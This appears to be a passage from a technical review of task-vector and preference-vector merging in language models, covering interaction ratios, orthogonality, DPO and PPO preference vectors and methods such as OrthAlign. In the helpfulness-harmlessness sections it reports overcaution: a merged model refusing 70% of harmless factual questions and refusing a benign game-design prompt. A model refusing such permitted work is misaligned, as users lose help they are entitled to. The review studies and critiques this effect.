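The most direct way to test whether two edits are independent is to add both to the model and compare its outputs with those it gives with each edit alone. Benchmark accuracy is only a rough measure of this, because outputs can change a good deal before a score does. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, a preprint from August 2026, instead compares the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next token. In its results, the same two edits interact strongly on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

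### An additive prediction

The researchers trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems, code, general instructions and safe responses to potentially harmful requests. They trained each adapter three times with different seeds. They rescaled the task vectors to the same length so that a short vector would not seem to combine well just because it changed the model little.

For each pair, they built the model $\theta_0 + \alpha\tau_A + \beta\tau_B$ at seven values of each coefficient, from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, which gives a 7 × 7 grid. At every point they recorded the model's logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. If the edits don't interact, the changes they make to the logits should add up:

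$$\ell_{\text{add}}(\alpha,\beta) = \ell(\alpha,0) + \ell(0,\beta) - \ell(0,0).$$

Each of the first two terms comes from a model with only one edit, at the same coefficient as in the merge. So if doubling an edit's coefficient more than doubles its effect, that doesn't count as an interaction.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical probability distributions and at most 0.69 for completely different ones. The interaction ratio is

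$$R = \frac{\text{average JSD between the merged model and the additive prediction}}{\text{average JSD between the merged model and the base model}}.$$

Both averages cover 60 prompts and the 36 grid points at which both coefficients are above zero.

Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability, and each edit alone raises the first token to 80%. Each edit multiplies the odds by 4, so the additive prediction is odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the merged model stays at 80% because the second edit repeats what the first did, $R$ is 46% at that point.

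If the merged model reaches 94%, $R$ is 0. Each edit then has the same effect with or without the other, so the edits are independent in the sense used so far. Weight disentanglement also requires each edit to leave outputs on the other task's inputs unchanged. Two edits with an interaction ratio of 0 could each make a model refuse more often, and the merged model would then refuse more than either edit's user wanted.

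### The same pair on different prompts

The main comparison is between two pairs that share the same code adapter.

| Prompts | $R$, code + mathematics | $R$, code + safety | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 (5.6 to 9.7) |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 (−0.03 to 4.1) |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 (−0.8 to 0.9) |

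The interaction ratio of the code and safety vectors is three times as high on instruction prompts as on mathematics prompts, although the cosine between the vectors is the same.

The pattern also appeared at other model sizes (0.5 and 7 billion weights), in Llama-3.1-8B, and after full fine-tuning of the smallest model. On code and instruction prompts, the difference between the pairs ranged from 3.0 to 10.6 points, and every interval excluded zero.

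On mathematics prompts, the interaction (the numerator of $R$) was 2.4 times as large for code and safety as for code and mathematics. The total change was also 2.3 times as large, so the ratios were nearly equal. On code prompts, the interaction was 4.7 times as large but the total change only 1.4 times. The near-zero difference on mathematics prompts applies only to the first token of the answer. Over whole reference answers to public mathematics problems, code and safety interacted more than code and mathematics by 1.9 points (0.9 to 2.9).

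### Random directions and repeated runs

To get reference points for the ratio, the researchers also combined the code vectors with random directions of the same length and with code vectors from other seeds.

| Added to a code vector | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.1% to 0.5%, across all four kinds of prompt |
| Mathematics vector | 2.5% on code prompts |
| Safety vector | 8.5% on code prompts |
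| Code vector from another seed | 9.3% on code prompts |

A random direction is almost exactly orthogonal to the code vector and combines with it almost perfectly, which is consistent with the geometric explanation. But a vector that has no effect on the outputs would also get a ratio near 0, because the merged model would behave like the model with only the code edit, which matches the additive prediction. The code edit alone makes the denominator large, so a large denominator wouldn't show that the random vector has any effect.

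Random vectors had little effect in the GPT-2 experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, but they ruined a model's mathematical ability in Altaf's experiment. A better control would be to lengthen the random vector until it changes the outputs as much as the mathematics vector does, then measure the ratio again. If the ratio stayed near 0, that would be much stronger evidence that unrelated directions can be added without interfering with each other.

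Two code vectors from different seeds had the highest ratio of all, although the researchers had predicted that this ratio, too, would be near the bottom of the scale. The high ratio makes sense if both vectors make much the same change, as in the 80% example. The researchers treat the value only as a rough upper reference point, because adding two such vectors also pushes the model's behaviour twice as far, and its response may no longer be proportional at that distance.

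They conclude that two edits interact more when their tasks are more closely related. The support for this is weaker than it looks, because the only evidence that code is more closely related to safety than to mathematics is the interaction itself.

The repeated runs also provide the clearest evidence on angles. The appendix to *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* compares average cosines but lists none for individual pairs. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, the average cosine between runs on the same task was only 0.018 higher than between runs on different tasks, a difference of about one degree near a right angle. The gap was 0.0045 for the smallest Qwen model, too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.039 for Llama.

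The appendix also reports a participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, of 16.7 for 18 task vectors from six tasks. The maximum is 18, or 17 if the calculation first subtracts the average vector. Apart from any component they all share, the vectors therefore point in almost entirely separate directions. Two code vectors from different seeds are probably about as close to orthogonal as a code vector and a mathematics vector, yet the code pair's interaction ratio is almost four times as high. LoRA's random starting matrices would explain the near-orthogonality.

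### Predicting unseen pairs

The researchers then added two tasks, summarising news articles and translating English into French. Before training these adapters, they predicted in writing that each new task would interact strongly with safety and instructions, weakly with mathematics, and somewhere in between with code. Checking each of the four "high" pairs against each of the two "low" pairs gives eight comparisons.

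All eight came out as predicted. Averaged over six kinds of prompt, the high pairs had ratios of 9.4% to 16.6%, and the low pairs 6.1% and 8.5%. The finer prediction, that high pairs would exceed middle pairs, held in only five of eight comparisons.

The eight correctly predicted comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same six pairs and the same adapters. The 1-in-256 chance of eight coin tosses all coming up heads therefore doesn't apply. The researchers instead counted the ways of assigning the labels high, high, middle and low to the four original tasks. There are twelve, and only the one they had chosen gets all eight comparisons right, so the exact p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, the smallest possible in this design.

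The predictions also worked only on some types of prompt. All eight held on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, and six held on translation prompts. Four held on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts, which is no better than guessing.

These predictions came from how the original tasks had behaved in earlier merges, not from the weights. Summaries of the weights, such as the cosine, sign conflicts and the overlap of main directions, failed to predict the unseen pairs. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a companion study by the preprint's first author, reports a rank correlation of 0.25 between the cosine and the interaction ratio on the nine unseen pairs. The size of the interaction inside the network had higher correlations, of 0.63 to 0.65. Nine pairs are too few to establish either relation, and a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with true values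 from about −0.5 to 0.8.

### How the prompt format changes the result

The adapters were trained on examples in the Alpaca instruction template. The researchers measured the difference between the two pairs again on 60 public code prompts, first without a template and then with each of two templates.

| Format of the same code prompts | Difference between the pairs, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
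| No template | 6.9 (3.7 to 10.9) |
| Alpaca, used in training | 0.3 (−0.2 to 0.9) |
| ChatML, not used in training | 12.5 (7.7 to 20.9) |

The difference almost disappears with the training template. With ChatML, the model's own chat format, it is larger than with no template, although the researchers had predicted that it would disappear there too.

Zhu traces the disappearance to the denominator of the ratio. With the training template, the total change from the base model was about 13 times as large as without it (0.32 against 0.025). The interaction itself didn't shrink, and in some cases it more than doubled. Because the adapters were trained on this template, they change the output far more when it is present, so the interaction is a small part of the total change.

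*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* interprets this as the template hiding interference. That is a fair warning for anyone who tests a merge in one format and uses it in another. But a developer who always uses the training template could reasonably treat the interaction as minor, because the intended effects are much larger in that format.

This reassurance doesn't extend to larger merges. In the training template, Zhu found that the ratio rose from 0.3% with two edits to 20% with four and 82% with six.

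Tests that run the generated code neither confirm nor rule out a moderate interaction. The contrast between the pairs was 4.1 points on one set of programming problems, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and −0.15 points on another.

### Interaction is not what makes merges collapse

If interaction caused merges to fail, removing it should repair them. Zhu tested this by adding six adapters at a coefficient of 1.5, which cut the average score on simple code tasks from about 0.9 to 0.42. Inside the network, the interaction is the difference between the merged model's hidden state and the state one would get by adding up the six edits' separate changes:

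$$I = h_{\text{merged}} - \Big[h_{\text{base}} + \sum_t (h_t - h_{\text{base}})\Big].$$

Subtracting $I$ from the hidden state while the model runs leaves only the separate effects. When Zhu did this near the output, at the last token of the prompt, the code score didn't change in any of the three seeds.

The model might have re-created the interaction as it wrote each new token, so Zhu also removed it at every position in the answer. The scores were still only 0.25 to 0.39, and removing the interaction made the results worse in two of the three seeds. In a second test, with three adapters at a coefficient of 2 on a 7-billion-weight model, removing the interaction recovered at most 4% of the loss.

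A merge can therefore fail even when no interaction between the edits remains, as the loss expansion also showed. In Zhu's experiments, the combined size of the separate changes caused the damage, and lowering the coefficients reduced the damage.

The interaction ratio is also a poor guide to which merging method works best. This table compares four methods on the same six adapters at a coefficient of 1.5. Trimming, the first step of TIES, keeps only the largest 20% of each task vector's entries.

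| Method | Code score | Interaction ratio | Distance of hidden states from the specialists' |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The best method has the highest interaction ratio, partly because the reference point differs between methods. TIES doesn't simply add task vectors, so an additive prediction isn't a natural standard for it. When Zhu used one common prediction for all four methods, their ratios differed by at most 0.015, which is too little to rank them. On the larger model, the ratio ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine settings, but not where the merges were most damaged.

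The distance between hidden states ranked the methods correctly, or nearly correctly, in both models' collapsed merges. This agrees with Cao, Ran and colleagues' findings on hidden states, but a correct ranking of only four methods is not especially hard to get.

These findings are strong evidence against using the interaction ratio to measure merge quality. They are much weaker evidence against using it to measure independence, because it was designed to detect departures from additivity and still does. The two studies also cover different conditions. With two edits at a coefficient of 1, the merges lost little on Zhu's tests, so there was hardly any collapse for the ratio to track. Those tests were also better at detecting failure than skill, since the base model scored 0.96 on code and the code specialist only 0.92.

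Zhu also writes that orthogonal displacements, which push a hidden state at right angles to the interaction term, make interference worse. This claim is not about adding orthogonal task vectors.

### Comparing tasks by their effects

Instead of measuring how two edits interact, one can compare what each does alone. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, do this for six families of image-text models, including CLIP. Such a model turns an image and a written description into two lists of numbers and scores the match by their cosine. Park and Cho fine-tuned each model on the eight image tasks of Ilharco and colleagues, then recorded how the score changed for a set of images and descriptions:

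$$D_{ij} = \text{score}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i, p_j) - \text{score}_{\text{base}}(x_i, p_j),$$

where $x_i$ is an image and $p_j$ a description. The resulting table, which they call a descriptor, has the same shape for every model. One can therefore compare edits to models with different architectures, whose task vectors don't even have the same number of entries.

Descriptors for the same task in different models had an average cosine of 0.47. Watanabe and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of only 0.0013 between the weights of same-task adapters for different CLIP models. The two studies used different models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Fine-tuning has similar effects on these models even though the weight changes look unrelated.

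Descriptors of different tasks in the same model had an average cosine of 0.23, but pairs varied widely. The cosine was 0.57 for the two satellite datasets, 0.32 to 0.44 among the three tasks involving digits, and −0.15 for cars and scenes. Ilharco and colleagues had also found the satellite and digit groups in their weight cosines, so the weights reflect some of this structure within a single model. The descriptors make it much easier to see, probably because they leave out weight changes that don't affect the scores.

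Park and Cho also used the descriptors to transfer tasks between models. For each task, they solved for a matrix that changes the target model's image representation in the way the descriptor requires. They combined tasks by adding the matrices. Adding two tasks learned by other models raised accuracy by 18.1 and 11.6 points, or 80% and 74% of the gain from the target model's own descriptors.

These edits provide an unusually clean test of whether the angle predicts lost accuracy. They change only the last layer, and each class's score is linear in the matrix, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect which class scores highest, so curvature can't complicate the result. Across 4,480 measurements of how much accuracy one task lost when another task's edit was added, the cosine between the two matrices had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the drop in accuracy.

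A measure based on the model's decisions did much better. For each image, Park and Cho calculated two quantities:

- **The margin:** how far the correct class leads its closest rival when only the image's own task edit is present.
- **The perturbation:** the most that the other edit changes any difference in score between the correct class and a rival.

If the margin is 0.08 and the perturbation is 0.05, the second edit can't change the answer, whatever the angle between the edits, but it might if the perturbation is 0.10. The loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the share of images whose margin was positive but no larger than the perturbation.

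That share is a very loose upper limit on the loss, averaging 22.7% when the actual loss was 1.45%. Calculating it requires labelled images and both edits' effects on them, and anyone who has those could simply add the edits and count the errors, so the share is useful for explaining the losses. When two edits affect each other's tasks, one effect is typically 3.6 times as large as the other, relative to the affected task's own descriptor. The cosine can't show this difference because it is symmetric.

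### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

Steering vectors, which change a model's activations rather than its weights, provide an example of orthogonal changes with similar effects. One experiment began with a vector that made the small chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer every request in computer code. An optimiser then searched for new vectors that produced nearly the same activations eight layers later, with each required to be exactly orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

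The search found over 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that mostly still made the model write code. These vectors span more than a third of the activation space's 2,048 dimensions.

A single "code" direction shared by all 800 new vectors could explain the result only if the model were extremely sensitive to it. The vectors are mutually orthogonal, so their squared cosines with any one direction can't add up to more than 1, and the typical cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035. The new vectors were about 20 units long, so each would typically contain at most 0.7 units of the shared direction, a tenth of the original vector's length of 7.

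The new vectors that were tested no longer produced code when scaled down to 7 units, so they were weaker than the original and needed their greater length, which may push the model into states it rarely reaches by itself. An optimiser also found them by searching for this effect, whereas nobody searches for task vectors this way. The result shows that orthogonal activation vectors can have the same effect, but not how often orthogonal task vectors do.

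The average of 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length is only $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, as long as each of them, which can make the vectors seem to combine badly. The average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal instead of code, but when it was scaled back up to full length, the model wrote code again.

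## Preferences and character traits

Most of the task vectors discussed so far came from tasks with their own inputs, such as traffic signs or programming problems. Preferences and character traits, such as honesty, caution or brevity, can affect a model's response to any prompt. Compositional control would be most useful here, because these are what people most want to adjust separately. Some pairs of preference updates have measured angles close to 90 degrees, while others are only 60 to 70 degrees apart. The pair that interfered with each other most when combined was nearly orthogonal.

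### How a preference becomes a vector

Preference data consists of prompts with two responses each, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on these pairs without first building a separate model to score responses. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability the model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ the same for a frozen copy of the starting model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

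$$-\log\sigma\!\left(b\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $b$ is a constant. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to where it started, by more than that of the rejected one.

DPO produces an ordinary task vector. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, go a step further and train two models per preference. One learns from the original labels and the other from the same pairs with the labels swapped, so it learns to be unhelpful, for example. The preference vector is the difference between the two:

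$$\phi = \theta_{+}-\theta_{-} = \tau_{+}-\tau_{-}.$$

The base weights cancel, as does anything that both models learned, such as the general style of the responses.

The first training step moves the two models in exactly opposite directions, so the cosine between $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ is −1. At that point each model still equals its frozen copy, so the bracket in the loss is zero for every pair, and swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the gradient. By the end of training, Liang and colleagues measured cosines of −0.71 to −0.47. If the two vectors are equally long, subtracting one from the other removes the part they share, which holds $(1+\cos)/2$ of each one's squared length, or 14% to 27%.

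They report that the full difference works better than the positive half alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25 and the helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00. But both versions used a coefficient of 1, and the difference of two equally long vectors with these cosines is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either of them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger edit rather than a cleaner one. Scaling the positive half to the same length as the full difference and comparing them again would settle this.

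### The measured angles

| Study | Vectors compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness, three models | 0.34 to 0.40 | 67° to 70° |
| Liang and colleagues | Same preference, different seeds, DPO | 0.979 to 0.999 | 3° to 12° |
| Liang and colleagues | Same preference, different seeds, PPO | 0.21 to 0.26 | 75° to 78° |
| Erdogan | Helpfulness and verbosity, layer by layer | Near 0 in most layers | About 90° |
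| Sun and colleagues | Three adapters for reasoning | 0.463 on average | 62° |
| Sun and colleagues | Four adapters for searching | 0.245 on average | 76° |

The fourth row comes from Erdogan (2026), *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, a small study of the one-billion-weight model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The last two rows come from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. Each adapter learned to prefer a larger model's responses over those of a smaller model from the same family.

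The cosine between helpfulness and harmlessness is 0.396, about three times the largest published value between tasks, which is 0.129 for two grid games. Repeated DPO runs give vectors that point in almost the same direction, so training noise isn't noticeably lowering the cosine. The correction for noise described earlier would leave it unchanged to three decimal places.

These preference vectors are not nearly orthogonal, then, and "independently fine-tuned" can't be the whole explanation for right angles elsewhere.

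### Where the overlap comes from

Liang and colleagues took both preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people judged the same pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This alone could produce a large cosine. At the first DPO step, each pair pushes the weights in some direction $d_i$ or its opposite, depending on which response the label favours. If these directions are equally long and unrelated to one another, the cosine between the two preferences' first steps is

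$$\cos \approx a-(1-a) = 2a-1,$$

where $a$ is the share of pairs on which the two labels favour the same response. Cosines of 0.34 to 0.40 would correspond to agreement on 67% to 70% of the pairs. Training continues long after the first step, so this is only a rough account, but anyone with the dataset could check it by counting.

The two preferences Erdogan studied came from separate datasets, UltraFeedback for helpfulness and HelpSteer2 for verbosity. The datasets had different prompts and responses, so the labels weren't linked through shared examples, which makes near-zero cosines less surprising.

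Within each domain, Sun and colleagues' adapters used the same questions, and all learned roughly the same thing, to prefer the better of two imperfect answers. They are more like repeated runs on one task than like separate adapters for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their starting point may matter even more. For a given matrix, Sun and colleagues compared each search adapter's 64 input directions with those of the other adapters. The average cosine of the angles between the two sets was 0.99, so the input directions almost coincide. For the output directions it was 0.28, compared with about 0.11 for random sets of 64 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

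The adapters probably agree so closely on the input side because those in the main experiments all used the same random seed, 42, and so started with the same matrix $A$. Separate random starts would not normally produce such close agreement. Pulici and colleagues' argument shrinks the cosine by a factor of $r/d_{\text{in}}$ when the starts are independent, but not when $A$ is shared. Here that factor would be $64/4096$, which would reduce cosines of 0.463 and 0.245 to about 0.007 and 0.004, within the range that Pulici and colleagues measured between adapters for different documents. Training would probably pull the separate $A$ matrices together somewhat, so the true values would be higher. Still, an incidental choice like the seed could determine whether two adapters look related or orthogonal. Sun and colleagues retrained every adapter with two other seeds, but they don't report cosines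 between adapters from different seeds.

The training method also matters. Liang and colleagues also built preference vectors with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes responses and a separate model scores them. With PPO, subtracting one model from the other reduced the agreement between runs. Agreement was 0.925 across separate runs of the helpful model and 0.874 across those of the unhelpful model, but only 0.257 for the differences between the two models.

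Liang and colleagues suggest that PPO is sensitive to noise in the scores. The individual models agree well, however, so noise can't be large compared with their total movement. It must be large compared with what remains after subtraction. Suppose all the task vectors are equally long, repeated runs of one model have a cosine of $\rho$, and the two opposite models have a cosine of $c$. If the noise is independent between runs, two preference vectors from different seeds have a cosine of

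$$\frac{\rho-c}{1-c}.$$

For DPO on the same model, $\rho = 0.998$ and $c = -0.711$ give 0.999, matching the measured value. For PPO, $\rho = 0.90$ and a result of 0.257 require $c \approx 0.86$. The helpful and unhelpful PPO models would then have moved in directions only about 30 degrees apart, and the subtraction would remove over 90% of each vector's squared length. Most of what remains differs from run to run.

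### Two coefficients at once

In this group, only Liang and colleagues varied two preference coefficients over a full grid. They set the helpfulness and harmlessness coefficients to five values each, from −1 to 1, on Llama-3.1-8B and scored the model's responses at all 25 combinations. Both scores moved smoothly in the intended direction, and raising one preference did little damage to the other.

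Liang and colleagues attribute this to the positive cosine between the helpfulness and harmlessness edits. They say the two traits partly agree, so the edits don't conflict. Ilharco and colleagues guessed nearly the opposite, that right angles help. The two explanations can't both be general, and neither group tested its own by changing the angle.

A good score on both preferences also doesn't show that each can be controlled separately. If the two vectors are equally long, adding one unit of helpfulness also moves the weights 0.396 units along the harmlessness vector. Coefficients of 1.19 for helpfulness and −0.47 for harmlessness would correct for this, moving the model one unit along the helpfulness vector while leaving its position along the harmlessness vector unchanged. If behaviour followed position in this way, overlapping vectors would not prevent separate control, because one could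 always solve for the right coefficients. Separate control would be difficult if the effect of combining the edits couldn't be predicted from the effect of each edit alone.

A second, finer grid, with coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5, showed mild trade-offs that were not visible in the first. Raising the coefficient for helpfulness or harmlessness did not consistently improve the other trait. The scores for both grids came from models trained on the same preference dataset as the vectors, so they may overstate the control a user would notice. A separate test in which people ranked responses is more reassuring, though it used only one setting of the coefficients. The merged model won 77.5% of comparisons on helpfulness, far ahead of the three rival methods, and 52.2% on harmlessness, where two of the rivals did better.

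One printed example suggests that the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors interact. The prompt is a question about how to design a game in which the player robs a convenience store and escapes. With the harmlessness vector alone, the model responds that such an escape is unrealistic but suggests a game about finding a way out through hidden passages. With the helpfulness vector alone, it describes how players might sneak past the clerk. With both, it refuses and responds that no game may involve cruelty, "simulated or otherwise". Adding the helpfulness vector appears to have made the refusal firmer, though a single example can't establish how often this happens.

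A model can score higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness while refusing far more harmless questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the PPO vectors beat the DPO vectors on helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25). But the model refused 70% of 817 harmless factual questions with the PPO vectors, compared with 10% with the DPO vectors.

### Adding honesty and emotional support

Liang and colleagues then added two traits to Llama-3.2-3B. One is honesty, meaning that the model admits uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge. The other, learned from counselling data, makes responses more emotionally supportive. Every vector had a coefficient of 1, so this experiment tests combining the edits but not adjusting their strength. The last row of the table is an additive prediction, calculated by adding the separate effects of the support and honesty vectors to the second row.

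| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Supportive | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |
| All four, if effects were additive | 1.92 | 2.69 | 5.81 | −0.34 |

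All four scores end up above the base model's, which Liang and colleagues count as a success with a slight cost. But the vectors did not control the traits separately. The support vector, meant to make the model kinder, also lowered the honesty score by 0.69, to below the base model's.

The additive prediction separates side effects from interference between edits. Most of the changes to other traits are side effects, which an edit has whether or not the other new edit is present. For harmlessness, the prediction is almost exact (2.69 against 2.67), so one could correct for the side effects by changing the coefficients. Helpfulness is the exception and shows interference in the strict sense, because the honesty vector raises it by 0.88 without the support vector and lowers it by 0.03 with it. These are single runs without error bars, and the four scores have different scales, so only differences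 within a column mean much.

Liang and colleagues measured conflict between preferences with the interference score from Task Singular Vectors. The score rose from 0.41 with two preferences to 1.08 or 1.16 with three and 2.33 with four. This increase, which they read as growing interference, comes mostly from adding up more pairs of preferences. The number of pairs rises at almost the same rate as the score, from one to three to six, so the overlap per pair hardly changes.

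### Nearly orthogonal updates that clash

Erdogan's experiment most directly tests whether a right angle between two updates is enough for combining them. He trained one update for helpfulness and one for verbosity, apparently aiming for shorter responses, using 6,000 preference pairs for each. He trained both with ordinary DPO and again with what he calls tangent-space DPO, which trains the linearised network from *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. In that network, the effects of two edits on the logits add up by construction.

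Accuracy in the table is the percentage of held-out preference pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Helpfulness coefficient | Verbosity coefficient | Ordinary DPO: helpfulness | Ordinary DPO: verbosity | Tangent-space DPO: helpfulness | Tangent-space DPO: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 79.9 | 27.9 | 78.5 | 30.5 |
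| 0 | 1 | 71.0 | 39.1 | 69.3 | 39.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 66.6 | 33.1 | 79.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 38.9 | 46.4 | 79.2 | 32.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 42.3 | 46.1 | 79.2 | 36.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 78.0 | 29.8 | 77.1 | 33.4 |

With ordinary DPO, the model's helpfulness accuracy is above 70% with either the helpfulness or the verbosity edit alone. Adding the verbosity edit with a coefficient of 0.4 to the full helpfulness edit lowers accuracy to 38.9%, so the model usually prefers the worse response. At the same verbosity coefficient, accuracy is 78.0% when the helpfulness coefficient is 0.6, so the helpfulness coefficient is a poor control because its effect reverses partway along its range.

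With tangent-space DPO, helpfulness stays within about a point as the verbosity coefficient rises from 0 to 1. Both methods produced updates with cosines near zero in most layers, so near-orthogonality can't explain why one pair interfered and the other didn't. Erdogan interprets the even lower tangent-space cosines as a sign of cleaner separation. A simpler explanation is that the linearised network responds additively to combined updates, whatever the angle between them.

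Even the tangent-space edits don't control verbosity and helpfulness independently. The verbosity edit reaches 39.6% verbosity accuracy alone, but only 36.5% when combined with the full helpfulness edit. Recovering the original accuracy requires a verbosity coefficient between 1.5 and 2. At a coefficient of 5, verbosity accuracy is 41.9%, but helpfulness accuracy falls to 73.9%.

This evidence has serious weaknesses. No setting reached 50% on verbosity, so neither method taught the model this preference better than guessing, and Erdogan concedes that the verbosity axis was hard to improve. After the conflicting edits are combined, both of the ordinary model's accuracies are roughly 40% to 50%, which looks more like a damaged model than one that has traded helpfulness for brevity. Scores for generated text can't settle the question because they vary under identical settings. The ordinary helpfulness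 edit alone scores 31.5 for helpfulness in one sweep and 50.5 in another. The ordinary edits also used learning rates two to five times as high as the tangent-space ones. The collapse is so abrupt that someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its size.

Erdogan varied the coefficients in three one-dimensional sweeps rather than over a grid. In one sweep the coefficients add up to 1, and in the other two the helpfulness coefficient stays at 1.

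He also looked for disentanglement in the activations by recording how each edit changed the model's final hidden state on a shared set of prompts. He then applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two sets of measurements that vary together most closely. The correlations fell faster across successive pairs of directions for tangent-space DPO than for ordinary DPO, and he concludes that linearised training separates the two preferences better. But the analysis measures whether the edits' effects vary together across prompts, not whether they push the activations the same way. Two edits could change the activations in orthogonal directions and still correlate perfectly if both have strong effects on the same prompts. A faster decline means that fewer dimensions vary together, which is compatible with either more or less interference.

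### Giving each preference its own directions

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, enforce separation while training. They treat any non-zero inner product between two preferences' gradients as a source of conflict, although a positive one means that a step towards one preference also helps the other. Their method trains the preferences in sequence:

1. Train the model on the first preference, such as harmlessness, and decompose the resulting update into directions ordered by strength.
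2. Select a set of the weakest output directions.
3. Train the next preference, projecting each gradient onto those directions so that the update can't act outside them.

Lin and colleagues decide how many directions to release by testing the model's behaviour. They point out that a direction with almost no influence at first can become important once the next preference has strengthened it. They therefore strengthen the weakest directions artificially and release the largest number that keeps the model's reward on safety prompts within a set tolerance. They evidently didn't consider orthogonality alone a sufficient guarantee either.

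The table compares their method with ordinary DPO after training on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The values are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model and preference data | Method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | DPO in sequence | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | DPO in sequence | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
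| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | DPO in sequence | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | OrthAlign | 78.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | DPO in sequence | 39.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | OrthAlign | 88.1 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

The gains in harmlessness are very large, ranging from 35 to 51 points. Ordinary training on later preferences erased most of the first one, while the projection preserved it. This is good evidence that restricting later training protects earlier training, but weaker evidence that orthogonality is the reason, because the projection also limits how much the later preferences can change the model. The missing control would restrict the later updates to the same number of directions, but ones that overlap with the safety update.

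On Llama-3, harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26, while helpfulness hardly changed from 14 upward. A larger set gives the second preference more freedom and may also include directions that the first one uses, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations either.

One theorem behind the method uses a safety score, where higher is better, and bounds how much an update outside the main safety directions can raise it, but safety requires a bound on how much the score can fall. The argument makes sense if the score is replaced with a loss, and it then resembles the earlier expansion around a trained model. However, the theorem's safety directions come from the curvature of the score, whereas the method uses the strongest directions of the weight update, which may differ. A second theorem states that orthogonal updates "eliminate destructive interference",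 but its proof shows only that their squared lengths add, which is a fact about distance rather than behaviour.

The separation also covers only output directions, so a later layer can still make the two updates' effects cancel.

In its main experiments, OrthAlign produces one model with a fixed balance between preferences, so it does not offer compositional control. The number of directions must be chosen before the next preference is trained. Nobody varied separate coefficients afterwards to test whether helpfulness could change while harmlessness stayed the same.

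### Habits of a search agent

Sun and colleagues' adapters overlap considerably but still combine well. A plain average of the four search adapters, reduced to the rank of one adapter, scored an average of 56.9 across seven question-answering tests, compared with 53.7 for the best single adapter and 50.7 for the original model. On reasoning, where the adapters have a higher average cosine, averaging scored 76.5, slightly below the best single adapter's 77.2. The two domains differ in too many other ways to attribute the weaker reasoning result to the angle.

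Their own merging method, Geometric Alignment Merging, does nearly the reverse of Task Singular Vectors. Before combining the adapters, it rotates each one's list of input and output directions to match a reference adapter as closely as possible. It then averages the lists and the strengths separately and multiplies the results back together. The rotation doesn't change what any single adapter does, but it keeps matching directions from cancelling in the average. The method scored 58.0 on search and 79.3 on reasoning. On one search test, it beat a version with the same length but no rotation by 0.97 points (interval 0.26 to 1.92), so aligning edits can improve a merge, as separating them can.

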